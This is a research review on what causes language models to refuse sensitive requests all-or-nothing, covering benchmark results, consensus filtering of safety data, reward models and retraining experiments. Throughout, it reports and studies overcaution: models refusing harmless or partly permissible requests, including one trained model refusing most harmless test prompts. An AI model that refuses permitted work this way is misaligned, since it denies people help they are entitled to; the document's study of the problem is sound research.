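# What causes all-or-nothing refusal in language models: data filtering, reward training, or something else

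## What all-or-nothing refusal is and what might cause it

All-or-nothing refusal is the tendency of safety-trained language models to either answer a sensitive request in full or decline all of it. They rarely give partial help, such as answering only the permissible part of the request or leaving out unsafe detail. Developers train models to refuse because answering some requests would help someone do harm. But many sensitive requests mix harmless and risky parts, and refusing these completely withholds more than safety requires. There are several competing explanations for this pattern, and they suggest different fixes.

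A car owner might write that thieves stole a neighbour's keyless car last night, and ask how they do it, what equipment they use and how to protect a car of the same make. Advice on protection is harmless, but a list of equipment with instructions for using it is risky. A full answer covers everything, including the device and the steps. Partial help explains in general terms that thieves can relay the key's radio signal to the car, recommends a signal-blocking pouch and a steering lock, and openly leaves out the equipment and the procedure. A refusal with alternatives declines the whole question and offers something the owner didn't ask for, such as help with an insurance letter. A bare refusal consists only of a line such as "I can't help with that."

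OpenAI's rules now allow a partial answer in a very similar case. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy under which a model may answer a question about car thieves' most effective strategies, but only with a broad overview of commonly known methods.

Researchers disagree about which replies fall between full refusal and full compliance. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses "partial compliance" for a reply that stays vague and never states a refusal, so the car reply above, which says it is leaving something out, would not qualify. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) counts any mixture of refusing and answering as a "partial refusal", even a self-contradictory reply that calls killing time at an airport unsafe and then suggests ways to do it. It classes a reply that only suggests alternatives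 as a full refusal. Percentages of "partial" replies therefore need to be reported with the definition used.

### When a model refuses, and what form the reply takes

People who complain about all-or-nothing refusal often treat two properties of a model as one. The first is how abruptly the chance of a refusal rises as requests become riskier. The second is whether the model ever gives partial help when only part of a request is acceptable.

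A sharp refusal threshold and the absence of partial help can be defined separately. Suppose a model answers a request $x$ in full with probability $p_{full}(x)$, gives partial help with probability $p_{part}(x)$ and refuses entirely with probability $p_{none}(x)$, where the three probabilities sum to one. The threshold is sharp if $p_{none}$ jumps from near zero to near one between two requests that differ only slightly. Partial help is absent if $p_{part}$ stays near zero even for requests with a permissible part.

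Neither property implies the other. A model that fully answers the car question on ten of twenty attempts and refuses outright on the other ten has a very soft threshold, but it never gives the owner partial help. Another model might switch from full answers to careful partial ones as soon as a request crosses the policy line, so it would have a sharp threshold and still give plenty of partial help.

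A sharp threshold is not a fault in itself, since a policy may require one. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal policy as $T(x) = 1$ if $x$ belongs to the set of requests the model should refuse, and $T(x) = 0$ otherwise. The trained model only approximates this policy, with a refusal probability $B(x)$ between 0 and 1 that changes more gradually, so it can also refuse harmless requests near the threshold. Both $T$ and $B$ describe a choice between refusing and complying, with no option for a partial answer, so the notation can express the threshold problem but not the problem of form.

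Sampling the same prompt repeatedly gives some idea of how sharp real refusal thresholds are. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (the parameter that controls how much chance enters the choice of words). Each reply was labelled "refuse", "partial" or "comply", and depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts changed label at least once. One request for harmful instructions got 3 refusals, 9 partial replies and 8 full ones. This is a small study by a single author, and some of the changes are grading noise, since two model judges agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement). Still, it is evidence against the idea that a model always makes the same decision on the same request. Most prompts never changed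 label, and labels were least consistent for copyright requests, where the harm itself is open to dispute.

### What the usual measurements miss

The best-known statistic on refusal is the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. XSTest measures it with 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The right reply to each safe prompt is a full answer, never partial help, so the test cannot show whether a model would help partially when that is the best reply. A model could have an over-refusal rate of zero and still either fully answer or fully refuse every request that mixes harmless and harmful parts.

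The rate at which a model refuses harmless requests is also a poor measure of how abruptly it switches from answering to refusing. The rate depends on where the line between the two sits, and a gradual switch and an abrupt one can produce the same rate. Boundary pairs (two closely matched requests, one to refuse and one to answer) are a better measure because they include requests just on either side of the line.

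Graders can also give a cautious partial reply to a harmful request the same label as a one-line refusal. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), evaluation frameworks have traditionally treated refusal as the only correct reply to an unsafe request, and graders' labels follow from that. The judge that *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) applies to XSTest and three other test sets has two categories, answer and refusal. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, labels partial compliance "complied" and redirection "refused". It counts general principles as compliance only if they are concrete enough to advance the harmful request.

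This is partly because partial refusals are hard to grade. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), agreement between annotators on partial refusals was only 48.57%, and automatic grading caught 41.67% of them. The next study suggests that a stricter definition helps.

### How often models give partial help

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent baseline. It tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen family on 200 harmful prompts across 14 categories of harm. The models ranged from older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each reply was labelled by whether it delivered all, a recognisable part or none of the requested output, regardless of any statement that the model would comply or refuse. Two human coders agreed on all 100 replies in a validation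 set, and the model judge that graded the full set matched the human labels on 95 of them.

Models did not comply in 77% of cases. They complied fully in 17% and partially in 4%, and a safety filter blocked the request in the remaining 2%. Full and partial compliance combined ranged from 8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 38% for Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode. Non-compliance also varied by type of harm, from 95% for violent crimes to 47% for specialised advice.

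Of the non-compliant replies, 23% were "bare", which Li and colleagues define as refusing without giving a reason. A bare refusal may still offer the user something else. Three older models account for much of the total. 92% of GPT-4o's refusals were bare, as were 77% and 68% of those from the two Llama 3.1 models. Across all models, 55% of refusals offered some alternative and 39% carried one out. In one codebook example, the reply declines to help hack into an account and then explains how to secure the user's own. That counts as non-compliance, though a more lenient grader might call it partial help, so the 4% figure probably underestimates partial help.

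A larger reservation is that these prompts were chosen for being harmful, and for many of them a complete refusal is the right reply. A shortage of partial help would be stronger evidence of all-or-nothing refusal on prompts where a partial answer makes sense.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests such cases in biology with 141 protein-design prompts in 47 sets of three. Each set keeps the task the same but changes the target, from a harmless human protein, to a protein from a dangerous pathogen, to one from the most tightly regulated agents and toxins. Nineteen models answered each prompt five times. Partial replies made up 15.8% of the total, well above the figure for plainly harmful prompts, and half of the 18 frontier models tended to hedge but still help at the riskiest level. Current models can evidently give partial replies. But as outright refusals increased,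 the share of partial replies fell from 18.0% on the benign targets to 13.5% on the riskiest, where one would expect them to be most useful. Strict refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95% across models.

The split is starker on harmless prompts that merely sound toxic. *UpSafe°C* (2025), which proposes a training method for adjustable safety, reports the three classes separately on a hard subset of OR-Bench, a large over-refusal test. The unmodified model fully refused 26.23% of the time and partially refused 2.20% of the time. Ordinary safety fine-tuning raised full refusals to 39.88% and cut partial ones to 0.98%, while the proposed method raised partial ones to 9.70%. The median full refusal was 48 characters long, about one short sentence.

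| Study | Requests and models | Full answer | Partial | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 200 harmful prompts, 16 models | 17% | 4% | 77% |
| Weidener and colleagues | 141 protein-design prompts, 19 models | 52.8% | 15.8% | 30.2% |
| *UpSafe°C* | Harmless but toxic-sounding prompts, unmodified model | 71.57% | 2.20% | 26.23% |
| Larsen | 876 harmful prompts, Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9% | 10.9% | 83.1% |
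| Röttger and colleagues | 250 safe prompts, GPT-4 in 2023 | 91.6% | 2% | 6.4% |

The rows use different definitions and requests, so the differences between them mean little. In every row, though, few replies (2% to 16%) fall between full compliance and full refusal. Zheng and colleagues found the same tendency in nine models from 2024 and 2025, which used partial compliance less often than other ways of declining. "All or nothing" therefore fairly describes a tendency, but it is an exaggeration if taken literally.

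### From training data to finished model

The competing explanations refer to different stages of training. A developer starts with a base model, which has learned to continue text from a very large corpus. The later stages teach it how to behave as an assistant.

The developer first gathers requests, writes or generates candidate replies, and has human raters or model judges label them against a written policy. A common judge is a guard model, which classifies requests or replies as safe, unsafe or refusing.

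The developer then filters the data, discarding examples that look wrong or doubtful. Consensus filtering, for example, keeps only the examples on which several raters or judges agree. Discarding can also be a side effect of how the data is generated. López-Ávila and colleagues prompted a model once per request to produce its own refusals and kept only those that a guard model accepted. This left 19.88% of the requests with no training example, and they point out that these may have been the hardest ones.

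In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate the example replies left after filtering. For preference training, raters or judges then choose the better of two replies to the same request. Some methods train the model directly on these pairs. Others use them to fit a reward model, which assigns a numerical score to any reply.

The reward model is used in the reinforcement learning (RL) stage. The model being trained writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers often combine several scores. For harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages the score from a general reward model with the score from a judge that labels each reply as a refusal or not. Such a judge has to put a partial reply in one of those two categories. Finer grading is feasible, since the same paper also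 contains a five-point scale of refusal severity with a separate step for partial refusals.

Developers repeat, merge or skip stages, and the finished product may include filters outside the model. Weidener and colleagues tested 15 control prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, and every refusal they recorded for Anthropic's models on those prompts was a content-filter block. A filter that blocks a whole reply is all-or-nothing by design, and its blocks don't show what the underlying model has learned.

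### The candidate causes

Filtering would remove examples before supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or from the comparisons used for preference training. Raters disagree most about requests near the boundary of what the policy allows, so a filter that keeps only examples raters agree on removes these. The model then sees clear cases for answering and clear cases for refusing, but few replies that answer part of a request and decline the rest.

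A badly calibrated reward model could cause all-or-nothing refusal during the RL stage. If it scores partial help below both a full answer and an outright refusal, training makes partial help rarer, even if the SFT examples contained plenty of it. Reward models often rate partial help low, although users prefer it to other kinds of refusal.

The third explanation is the refusal direction, a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that separates refused requests from answered ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that this one direction controls whether a chat model refuses, which suggests that refusal is either on or off, with no partial answer in between. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found several distinct directions, though steering along each of them leads to the same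 trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

Shallow safety training would arise in SFT, preference training or RL. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) claims that safety training changes the model's output probabilities mainly over the first few words of a reply, and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) still describes standard methods this way. If those words determine the rest of the reply, one that begins with an apology continues as a refusal, and one that begins by agreeing continues as a full answer. The model would have learned little about stopping partway through an answer.

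Of these explanations, the refusal direction describes a mechanism in the finished model, while filtering, reward scores and shallow training describe how the model came to be that way. Evidence for a refusal direction therefore does not count against the other three, since filtered data or a skewed reward could have produced that direction. Researchers who show that it exists still have to explain why training left it there.

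A fifth possible cause is the written policy that guides training, which may itself have been binary. Yuan and colleagues describe OpenAI's earlier rules on illicit behaviour as "effectively binary". Raters who apply such a policy choose between two labels, the example replies either comply fully or refuse, and training rewards whichever response is correct under the policy. A developer could then fix the data filter and the reward model and still see all-or-nothing refusals, because the policy never included partial help as a correct response.

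## Filtering safety data by agreement

A consensus filter keeps a training example only if enough raters, human or model, give it the same label, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Some filters require all raters to agree, while others need only five out of six, for example. For preference data, the raters vote on which of two replies is better.

Developers filter by agreement mainly to guard against careless labels. Suppose a reply is plainly safe, and each rater independently has a 5% chance of marking it unsafe by mistake. If three raters vote and the developer accepts the majority, the label is wrong about once in 140 cases. If the developer keeps only unanimous votes, about one in 7,000 of the remaining labels is wrong, but this discards 14% of the examples.

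The method also takes little work, because nobody has to work out the right answer to a disputed example. It removes contradictions from the training data as well. If one request is paired with a refusal and a nearly identical one with a full answer, training on the two examples pushes the probability of refusal in opposite directions.

### What a vote removes

The same calculation gives a different result for borderline requests. Let $p$ be the probability that a rater calls an example safe. If raters judge independently, a unanimous vote of three keeps the share

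$$K_3(p) = p^3 + (1-p)^3 = 1 - 3p(1-p)$$

and a rule that requires at least five of six raters to agree keeps

$$K_{5/6}(p) = p^6 + 6p^5(1-p) + 6p(1-p)^5 + (1-p)^6.$$

| Chance that a rater says "safe" | Kept by a unanimous vote of three | Kept by five of six |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 97% |
| 90% | 73% | 89% |
| 80% | 52% | 66% |
| 70% | 37% | 43% |
| 50% | 25% | 22% |

The five-of-six rule keeps more of the clear examples than the unanimous rule, but slightly fewer of the examples that divide raters evenly. Suppose a dataset has 900 clear examples ($p = 0.95$) and 100 evenly disputed ones ($p = 0.5$). The unanimous rule keeps about 772 clear examples and 25 disputed ones, so the disputed share falls from 10% to 3.1%. The five-of-six rule keeps about 870 and 22, and the disputed share falls to 2.5%. A developer who checks only how much data remains would think the five-of-six rule more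 lenient and miss that it removes more of the disputed examples.

The disputed examples that survive also have misleading labels. At $p = 0.5$, half of them are unanimously labeled "safe" and half "unsafe", by chance. If the developer stores only the final label, these examples look the same as the clear cases.

Such a filter could make partial help rarer even when the original data contains plenty of it. When the owner asks how thieves steal keyless cars, almost every rater will call a flat refusal safe, say 98% of them. A reply that explains the relay trick in general terms but leaves out the equipment might get "safe" from 70%. If the filter keeps only replies on which three raters agree, 94% of the refusals stay in the data labelled safe, but only 34% of the partial replies do. If the developer started with equal numbers of each, refusals now make up 73% of the replies labelled safe.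 The 98% and 70% are assumptions, and the size of the effect depends on the gap between them.

Real raters aren't independent either. Model judges trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and then they agree more often than the formula predicts. As a result, the filter removes fewer examples but lets through the judges' shared errors.

### How often raters disagree about safety

How much data a vote removes depends on how often raters disagree. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had two GPT-4o models and three Qwen models label replies from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, focusing on its category for drugs, weapons and banned substances. Pairs of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the examples, and even models from the same family disagreed.

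Those rates determine how many examples a unanimous vote discards. When three judges choose between two labels and split, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the share of split votes is 1.5 times the average pairwise disagreement, whether or not the judges are independent. With disagreement of 10% to 20%, a unanimous rule for three such judges would discard 15% to 30% of the examples. The same rule for human raters would probably discard more, since Oesterling and colleagues cite earlier findings that people disagree about safety more than models do. They estimate that relabelling BeaverTails with different people could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels.

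The same five models also labelled WildGuardMix, a second safety dataset. Both datasets lack detailed guidelines and label each reply only "safe" or "unsafe", so a rater can't record that a reply gives slightly too much detail. To see what drove each judge's decisions, the researchers fitted simple models that predict a label from concepts in the text, such as "ammunition". These predicted the original human labels with 90% accuracy on the BeaverTails subset and 76% on WildGuardMix. The concepts came from BeaverTails, which may explain part of the gap.

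If labels follow the topic this closely, raters might mark down a careful partial reply because it mentions the same dangerous things as a full answer. But another test in the paper suggests that model judges do respond to the level of detail. The researchers had GPT-4o make small edits to replies that a judge had called unsafe. Typical edits swapped a dangerous item for a harmless one, removed the names of chemicals or made instructions vaguer, and a large proportion of the edited replies then got a "safe" label. The result is ambiguous because some edits only added a disclaimer. Still, it gives reason to doubt that judges routinely reject partial help, and the 70% in the car example could be too low.

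DICES, a set of 350 conversations that 123 people each rated for safety, shows another reason people disagree about in-between replies. Oesterling and colleagues compared each person's labelling pattern with the labels of safety experts. Some raters marked a reply unsafe when the model changed the subject instead of openly refusing or correcting the user. Others objected to friendly follow-up questions on a harmful topic. The experts had labelled these replies safe, but the written policy didn't settle either case. Changing the subject answers nothing, so it isn't partial help as defined here. But the raters objected because the model had failed to reject the request, and they could object to a partial answer for the same reason.

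A third group had misunderstood the task and labelled whole conversations unsafe because of what the user wrote, even when the model responded safely. Oesterling and colleagues separate such misunderstandings from ambiguous policies and differences in values because each needs a different remedy. Misunderstandings need better instructions, ambiguous policies need clearer wording, and differences in values need a decision about whose view should count. In one case, college-educated raters tended to call a reply that suggested tea for a cough unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less called it safe. A consensus filter discards all three kinds of disagreement, although only the misunderstandings are label noise.

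Disagreement is at least as common when raters compare two replies. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual votes behind two general preference datasets for which only combined labels had been public. In MultiPref, four people judged each of 10,000 pairs, and they disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of pairs, not counting cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each, raters disagreed in 24% of pairs. Both datasets cover all kinds of requests, and most disagreements were about things like length and format.

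Annotators in MultiPref often disagreed about refusals, but seldom about whether to refuse at all. Of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues analysed by hand, 5% involved a choice between complying and refusing, while 20% involved a choice between two refusals. The corresponding figures for HelpSteer2 were 4% and 0%. In one MultiPref pair, both replies to a loaded question about an ethnic group challenged its premise, but in different ways. The percentages are rough, because the researchers built their categories on 100 examples from each dataset and checked them on 50 more. If they are roughly right, filtering data like MultiPref's by agreement removes many comparisons between different ways of declining, which a model needs to learn that one way is better than another.

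The original public release of HelpSteer2, for example, contained about 10,000 pairs because its developers had left out the examples with high disagreement.

### Majority labels and soft labels

Many developers keep disputed pairs rather than dropping them, and record the majority's choice as a hard label. They could instead record the share of raters on each side as a soft label, or train on every individual vote, which has much the same effect.

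The difference matters for a reward model. The standard approach, called Bradley–Terry, gives replies $A$ and $B$ the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers $A$ to $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Write $d = r_A - r_B$, and let $q$ be the share of raters who prefer $A$. Training on every vote minimises

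$$-q \log \sigma(d) - (1-q)\log(1-\sigma(d)),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(d) = q$, or $d = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. If three of four raters prefer $A$, the ideal gap between the scores is about 1.1. If they split evenly, it is zero. With a hard label, $q$ becomes 1 for any majority however narrow, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

Soft labels helped less in practice than this derivation implies. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on either majority labels or all individual votes, then tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed on a winner, the model trained on majority labels gave the reply it scored higher a 79% chance of winning, and the model trained on all votes gave 67%. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%, although the right answer was close to 50%. Training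 on all votes lowered the model's confidence on both kinds of pairs but didn't make it good at telling disputed pairs from clear ones.

The researchers conclude that standard reward models favour one reply in disputed pairs about as strongly as in agreed ones, but some of their results show a weaker preference in disputed pairs. One HelpSteer2 model, trained to predict average scores on a five-point scale, scored the two replies 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they disagreed and 0.86 when most called it a tie. The gap shrank when raters disagreed, but the model still scored one reply clearly higher when most raters saw no winner. A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply was better at identifying disputed pairs. Its AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, was 0.16 higher than that of standard models.

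Both training sets in this comparison included the disputed pairs, so the experiment shows the effect of how developers combine votes but doesn't show what a reward model learns after filtering. It does suggest that keeping disputed pairs isn't enough. If three of four raters prefer a flat refusal to partial help, a majority label records the same preference for refusal as a unanimous vote would.

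### A filter that kept 12% of the pairs

Filtering can remove most of a safety dataset. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* started with 92,840 preference pairs from two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The goal was clean data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to raise the probability of the chosen reply in each pair relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. A single model judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe, and the paper kept a pair only if the chosen reply was safe and the rejected one unsafe. That left 10,931 pairs, or 11.8%.

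The filter resembles a consensus vote in that it keeps a pair only if the judge's two labels both support the original rater's preference, but only one judge labelled each reply.

The researchers had good reasons for the rule. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the chosen reply is only the safer of the two, and the judge found it unsafe in 82.2% of pairs. When one user asks how to hide a licence plate to get free petrol, for example, the chosen reply offers advice. In HH-RLHF, the rejected reply is often just the less helpful one, and 87.2% of rejected replies were safe. When a user asks for a senator's home address, the chosen reply is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a polite refusal. A developer who treated chosen replies as safe and rejected replies as unsafe in either dataset would train the wrong behaviour.

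The published percentages are enough to work out which pairs the filter removed:

| Chosen reply, rejected reply | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, unsafe | 6,962 | 3,969 | Kept |
| Safe, safe | about 770 | about 42,200 | Discarded |
| Unsafe, unsafe | about 35,600 | about 2,400 | Discarded |
| Unsafe, safe | 100–200 | about 900 | Discarded |

Very few pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF can have strictly inverted safety labels, although the paper describes the labels as "effectively inverted". The judge found only 2.1% of rejected replies safe, so at most 2.1% of pairs could have an unsafe chosen reply and a safe rejected one. Nearly all the discarded pairs consist of two unsafe replies.

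The roughly 43,000 discarded pairs with two safe replies matter most for all-or-nothing refusal. They make up slightly more than half of everything the filter discarded. A pair that teaches a model to prefer partial help to a flat refusal must have two safe replies, because both are acceptable and one is more useful. This implies that the rule removes every such pair the judge labels correctly, though the paper doesn't draw that inference. Partial help can still be the chosen reply when the alternative is an unsafe full answer, but it is never chosen over a refusal, so these pairs don't directly reward the model for giving partial help when it could refuse.

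Pairs with two unsafe replies may also be useful. When a rater prefers the less harmful reply, the pair contains information about degrees of harm that a safe-or-unsafe label discards. But training directly on these pairs would make an unsafe reply more likely, so a developer would need to use them in some other way.

It is not known how many of the 43,000 pairs compare partial help with refusal. HH-RLHF includes many ordinary conversations, and a pair of harmless replies to a harmless question has no bearing on refusal. Some pairs may also be mislabeled. GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether replies were safe, agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 replies to harmful test prompts, and in 13 of its 14 errors it called an unsafe reply safe. If it made similar errors on the training data, some of the pairs labeled as two safe replies contain an unsafe one. Three other judges agreed with the human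 labels between 82% and 91% of the time, so a different judge would have produced a different set of pairs.

The researchers started from three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose built-in refusals had already been removed. They trained these models on the filtered pairs using both standard DPO and their own method, which presents easier pairs first. The trained models rarely over-refused, with rates between 0.0% and 1.6% on XSTest. So training on a very one-sided dataset need not make a model refuse harmless requests. But the researchers did not measure partial help, and they trained no model on the unfiltered pairs for comparison.

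The researchers also trained on a second dataset, and the results give some support to the case for clean data. This dataset contained 45,175 pairs built from BeaverTails, about four times as many as the first, and again paired a safe reply with an unsafe one. The researchers suspect its labels are noisier. After standard DPO, LLaMA-3-8B gave harmful replies to 22% of test prompts when trained on the smaller dataset and 72% when trained on the larger one, averaged over three benchmarks. Label noise is one of several possible causes, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and in how many pairs share a prompt, and the larger one had only a single training run.

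### Do difficult examples help or hurt?

Research on general preference training offers a stronger argument for dropping difficult examples. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that some preference pairs are too difficult for a given model to learn from. The researchers split the data in half, trained a model on each half with DPO and measured its loss on the other half. After three such splits, they ranked every pair by its average loss and trained the final model on the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback, a large general-purpose dataset.

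This method raised Mistral-7B's win rate from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a model judge compares replies with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-3-8B's win rate rose from 15.5% to 25.3%. Bad labels didn't seem to be the main problem, because swapping the chosen and rejected replies in the hardest 40% of a smaller dataset brought no improvement. Larger models could also be trained on more of the difficult data. The best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion.

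In the same study, filtering out difficult examples raised the overall win rate but made a model worse at mathematics. Mathematical problems were common among the difficult examples, and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO but 14.5% after training on the easy half. Training on the easiest 60% gave a score of 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the drop to answers in the wrong format. Filtering could have a similar effect on partial help if the examples that teach it are mostly contested, but this is an analogy that the study did not test.

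In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion that difficult pairs should be removed. They call a pair difficult if a model judge gave its two replies nearly equal ratings, as it did for 7,387 pairs in UltraFeedback. They agree that DPO handles such pairs badly. When two replies are very similar, DPO can lower the probability of both, including the preferred one. They therefore train on the clear pairs with DPO, then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the difficult ones, so that the model imitates the preferred reply and ignores the other.

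For LLaMA-3-8B, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.37% with DPO to 14.42%. Gao and colleagues' filtering method scored 8.85% on the same test. But on Arena-Hard, another benchmark judged by a model, the new method scored 16.6%, below both DPO (20.4%) and filtering (20.5%). When Pang and colleagues doubled the rating gap that counted as close, the new method's adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped to 6.48%, below ordinary DPO.

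Both teams found that difficult pairs do damage under DPO, but they differ over whether a developer should discard those pairs or train on them in another way. Training on them in another way is attractive for partial help, because a good partial answer and a good refusal might well get similar ratings. SFT could teach the model to write the partial answer even if it isn't rated clearly higher than the refusal.

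That extension is speculative, because "difficult" means something different in each case. Gao and colleagues measured how much trouble a model had with a pair, Pang and colleagues measured how close two ratings were, and a consensus filter measures disagreement between raters. An arithmetic problem can be very hard for a small model even when every rater agrees on the answer. The hardest examples that Gao and colleagues print include requests to add punctuation and to explain machine learning, and none concerns safety.

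Neither study measured refusal in its main experiments. Both used general chat benchmarks, which are a poor substitute. Zhang and colleagues found that model judges pick a clear winner even when people disagree, and that in some of these cases the judges penalise a model for refusing an unsafe request or asking what the user meant. Of the training experiments described here, only those in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* tested how models handle sensitive requests. These experiments measured how often a model gave a harmful reply to a harmful prompt and how often it refused a harmless one, but neither rate shows whether the model ever gives partial help.

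Agreement filters remove contested cases, and a rule that requires one safe and one unsafe reply also removes comparisons between partial help and refusal. To find out whether losing this data makes a model's refusals all-or-nothing, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models, one with the contested examples and one without, and count how often each gives partial help.

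## Putting dropped and borderline requests back into training

López-Ávila and colleagues came closest to comparing training with and without filtering. They recorded which requests their filter discarded, put them back and retrained the model. Their study concerns political persuasion, where a civics tutor, for example, might have to refuse requests for propaganda and still answer factual questions about the same election. Qwen3-8B, the open model they trained, initially refused only 9.47% of the requests that the policy forbids, so it had to learn nearly the whole policy from the new data.

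### How requests dropped out

The researchers started with a large set of political requests that the model should refuse. They put an instruction to refuse in front of each one, and Qwen3-8B wrote one reply. If the guard model, WildGuard, classified the reply as a refusal, the researchers added the request and reply to the training data without the instruction, so that the model would learn to refuse without being told to.

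In the run that recorded failures, 8,009 of 40,293 requests (19.88%) dropped out. One failed because WildGuard's output was unreadable. In the other 8,008 cases, WildGuard classified the model's response as not a refusal, despite the instruction.

A consensus filter removes examples that raters disagree about. Here, a single guard model checked each reply, and a request failed because Qwen3-8B answered it. The two methods may well remove some of the same requests, since a model is likely to answer a mild request for political advocacy and raters are likely to disagree about it. But López-Ávila and colleagues didn't collect the ratings needed to check this.

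Their pipeline adapts a recipe from *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026). In one test, Lee and colleagues left out the instruction to refuse, sampled five replies to each prompt and kept the prompt only if a guard model classified all five as safe. A prompt that the model handles safely half the time has only about a 3% chance of being kept.

Training on the surviving prompts didn't help. Qwen3-8B's average failure rate, which combines harmful replies on three benchmarks with over-refusal on XSTest, was 19.6% before training and 21.3% afterwards. With the main recipe, it fell to 4.5%. The unanimous rule probably kept mostly prompts the model already handled well. But the main recipe also used the instruction to refuse, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

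López-Ávila and colleagues tried two ways of restoring the dropped requests. Graft gives each one a refusal borrowed from another request, worded generally enough to fit almost any request. Escalate samples the model again on the same request, first with the original instruction and then with a stronger instruction. After up to four tiers of retries, only 79 requests (0.20%) still had no refusal. The researchers also combined the two methods, running Escalate first and then using Graft for requests that still had no refusal.

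Graft takes less work, while Escalate produces a refusal written for the specific request. Both strategies pair every restored request with a refusal, never with partial help, so the experiment can only show what happens when a developer restores hard requests as cases to refuse. It can't show whether partial answers would have made the model less all-or-nothing.

### What the restored requests changed

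Training Qwen3-8B only on the refusals completed by Escalate made it refuse almost indiscriminately. After four epochs (passes through the data), it refused 84.75% of the forbidden political requests. Its average rate of unsafe replies on three general harm benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, even though all the training requests were political. But it also refused 74% of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 2% before training.

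This rise should not be attributed to the restored requests, because the 2% was measured before the model was trained on any of the roughly 40,000 refusals, restored or otherwise. The training data also contained no answered requests, so a model that refused everything would have fitted it perfectly.

A fairer test compares single-shot data, which lacks the failed requests, with repaired data at the same epoch. López-Ávila and colleagues report this comparison for Graft at epoch 4, after adding about 5,000 answered requests to both datasets. They ran it once with replies from SafeChain, an existing dataset whose replies come from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and once with replies that Qwen3-8B wrote itself.

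| Source of the answered examples | XSTest over-refusal, single-shot | XSTest over-refusal, Graft |
|---|---|---|
| Another model (SafeChain) | 15.2% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-8B itself | 5.2% | 4.4% |

Restoring the dropped requests with SafeChain replies appears to raise over-refusal by ten percentage points. Restoring them with Qwen3-8B's own replies lowers it by two prompts out of 250. When the researchers repeated three of their training recipes with a second random seed, XSTest results at the same epoch differed by up to eight points. The ten-point rise is therefore only slightly larger than what chance alone can produce, and the two-prompt drop is too small to be meaningful.

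The two datasets also differ by more than the restored requests. The single-shot training set has 32,405 refusals and comes from a different generation run from the one in which the researchers counted 8,009 failures. Graft also adds refusals without adding answered examples, which raises the ratio of refusals to answers from about 6.5 to 8. Adding eight thousand refusals of easy requests might have had the same effect as restoring the hard ones.

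A rougher comparison at epoch 12 suggests that the restored requests teach some of the intended policy. With SafeChain replies and a set of borderline examples added, the single-shot model refused 74.8% of forbidden political requests and the Graft model refused 82.8%. Over-refusal on XSTest was 9.0% for the single-shot model and 13.2% for the Graft model. The borderline examples came from two slightly different builds, so these figures are only suggestive. López-Ávila and colleagues decline to rank the repair strategies.

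Changing the replies had a larger effect than restoring the requests. The two sets of answered examples share 4,953 identical prompts, yet replacing SafeChain's replies with Qwen3-8B's own cut over-refusal by 10 points with single-shot data and by almost 21 points with Graft. Adding 8,000 refusals changed over-refusal by at most 10 points. Which examples are missing and what replies they have when restored matter more than how many there are.

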